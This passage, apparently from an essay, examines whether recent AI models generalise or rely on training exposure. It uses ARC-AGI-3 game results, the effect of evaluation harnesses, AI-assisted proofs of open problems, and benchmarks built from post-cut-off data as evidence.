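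The paper's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of whole numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC-AGI material, but not that it had trained on millions of invented puzzles. It could have learned the colour scheme from the public puzzles and from web pages about them. The Foundation says only that it believes dense training took place, and leaves open whether developers intended it. In response, it made the next hidden set deliberately unlike the public one.

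### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game doesn't explain the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Only 25 games are public, while 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the contest.

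To keep the games distinct, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If such a program existed, the two games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a person of roughly median efficiency completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level scores

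$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

so later levels count for more, and great efficiency on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. Suppose a model matches the person on the first three of five levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

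The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above what an ordinary person achieves at the first attempt.

### Scores on version 3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which also scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to figure out how the game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea.

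In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. This shortcut happened to work on the first level, but the second required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus never recovered.

Part of the problem was the harness, the program that runs the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. The model had to work out the game again at every move from a record of moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

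GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models, both in the standard harness and in one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
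| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. But the title overstates the harness's effect. Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory features, on games easier than the hidden ones, so most of the rise to 99.9% must come from the model.

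The provider's harness also seems the fairer test of learning, because it gives no advice about the games and lets the model remember its reasoning from earlier moves, as human players can. The standard harness also tests how well a model can pass on what it knows in written notes, which is a useful but separate skill.

In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These counts exclude Astra's thinking, which was expensive. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

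Astra's notes suggest it was working out rules. It recorded positions, the lengths of moving parts and planned sequences of moves in a compact notation it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

### What remains unknown about Astra's training

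OpenAI has disclosed little that would explain the jump. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run was the company's largest, used more than 100,000 GPUs, and was the first in which other models played a significant part in supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research in general terms but doesn't describe the training tasks. Astra may have practised on thousands of generated games, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

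Such practice would matter less here than on versions 1 and 2, because the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones and a model can't memorise their rules in advance. It could still learn general habits, such as trying each key once and writing down what changed. These habits also work in new games, so they count as generalisable reasoning even if a developer trained them with this benchmark in mind. But they would be weaker evidence that the model can cope with novelty outside games.

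Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's leaderboard for November 2026 lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores in the standard harness are lower, and the models rank in a different order. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with its provider's features.

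Models with similar scores on version 2 can differ enormously on version 3.

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |

One would expect this if some models got their version 2 scores through dense practice. But version 3 also requires exploration and a long memory, which version 2 does not test, and the leaderboard doesn't show which harness each model used. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the makers' argument.

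Smaller open models can do far better with a suitable harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that used an open Qwen model without internet access. The agent tested ideas in short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the contest's version 3 leaderboard and 87.22% on version 2. Its parameters never changed in response to the test games, though some submissions used parameters from earlier reinforcement learning.

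A harness can also contain solutions that people worked out in advance. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Frieder's agent had to play hidden games, so a stored strategy for particular games would not have been enough.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not consider it proof of general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

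### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot recall the proof of an open problem, because no proof existed when it was trained. However, a problem thought to be open may already have been solved in an obscure paper. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains a list of Erdős problems had missed.

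A model is very unlikely to have already seen a proof of a famous open problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Mathematicians have studied both problems for so long that they are unlikely to have missed an existing proof.

Another possible explanation is guessing. Someone can refute a conjecture by trying candidates until they find a counterexample, much as Pang and Wang's model tried whole strings. But the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so trying candidates could never have proved it.

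New proofs can still use old methods. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. An improvement like the one to 186 may come from extending known techniques. Known techniques had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but its proof could also combine existing ideas in a way that nobody had tried.

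Recombination on this scale is hard to dismiss as pattern-matching. Suppose a proof uses 20 results in a particular order, chosen from 1,000 that the model knows. There are $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ such sequences, so the model must be very good at judging which result might help next. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing results. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues distinguished between applying skills one after another and merging them into something new. Sorting the recent proofs in this way would be more informative, but nobody has done it.

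These successes are also weak evidence of reliability, for the same reason that pass@k with a large $k$ is. A laboratory can make thousands of attempts at a problem and needs only one to succeed, because mathematicians or a proof checker can recognise a correct proof. People may also have chosen the problems and guided the work, as Alpöge presumably did.

### Checkable and open-ended work

OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of where the model is weaker. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, but 50.0% on the company's internal design tasks. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 14.6 points in mathematics and 2.6 points on the design tasks.

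Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, because one set of tasks may simply be harder than another.

But novelty is unlikely to explain the difference between the game and design results. The hidden games were new, and GPT-6.2 completed them with a perfect score, while the pretraining data contains many examples of design work. One difference is that a model gets a signal when it completes a level of a game, but none when its design will confuse users.

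In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the same divide more widely, as a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, had called GPT-6 Astra impressive in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" (2026), but predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and run into many problems on open-ended tasks.

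Current training methods would produce such a gap, because RLVR has no automatic check for, say, whether a report emphasises the right finding. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a subject if the base model knows enough about it and the subject provides exact feedback on correctness. By this account, models learn good strategies for checkable tasks and carry only some of them over to other work.

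Developers can use another model as a judge when no exact check exists. But models tend to favour their own output, and a biased judge would reward the faults it shares with the model being trained.

Part of the gap may simply be due to missing context. People who work in an organisation know what their colleagues want, and a model that gets only a written brief may fail because it lacks that knowledge.

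### How models compare with people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known statement of the sceptical view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well in contests, he said, will probably have the better career. He suggested that developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so models can score well on them and still perform poorly in real use.

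Chollet's view has changed more visibly. In December 2024, he wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. In April 2026, he and his colleagues still argued in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that models reason well only in subjects they know, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowing the subject. They also expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. Astra proved that expectation wrong within five months. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

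Human reasoning also depends on familiar material, so the contrast with people was probably too sharp. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people choose the wrong cards to turn over when testing a rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule with the same logic is about under-age drinking. People may still need much less familiar material than models do.

Astra's result is consistent with Sutskever's argument, because the two concern different kinds of efficiency. Astra learns a new game from fewer actions than a typical person, but only after training on far more text and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Sutskever's student with 100 hours of practice is efficient over the whole course of learning, and nobody has shown this for a large language model. The new proofs, however, are hard to explain if models only repeat techniques they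 have practised.

### Tests built around a cut-off date

Events after a model's training data ends can supply new test questions. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had read about the flaws it uses, so the company built a second test from flaws of the previous three months.

| Model | Original test | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
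|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so recall may not explain the whole difference. But a perfect score on the original test is clearly a poor guide to how Astra does on unfamiliar flaws. The comparison between models is more encouraging, since Astra solved about seven times as much of the new test as Sol did.

Researchers go much further when they use a historical cut-off, training a model from scratch on text from before a certain date and then asking it for something that people discovered later. The model cannot recall the discovery from its training text, and researchers can check its answer because they already know the right one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious version, as The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026). He would test whether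 a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Asking a model with only the knowledge available in 1911 to discover general relativity would still partly test recombination. Physicists already had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would have to combine these ideas and find the equations that connect them, which took Einstein several more years. It could then check its theory against Mercury's orbit.

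Keeping modern knowledge out of the training data would be difficult. Later editions of old books contain modern introductions and notes, and scanned books can have the wrong date. Post-training can also leak modern knowledge, because instructions and example answers written today reflect what people now know. Even a question can reveal too much, since asking whether gravity might be a property of curved space supplies the central idea of general relativity.

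Small models of this kind already exist. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Each was trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, about 250 times less than the Nemotron model in the RLP experiments. They are meant for studying how people in the past wrote and thought, and models this small are unlikely to make discoveries in physics. If one failed Hassabis's test, the reason could be too little text or too few parameters, so we would learn little about whether larger models can reason their way to a new theory.
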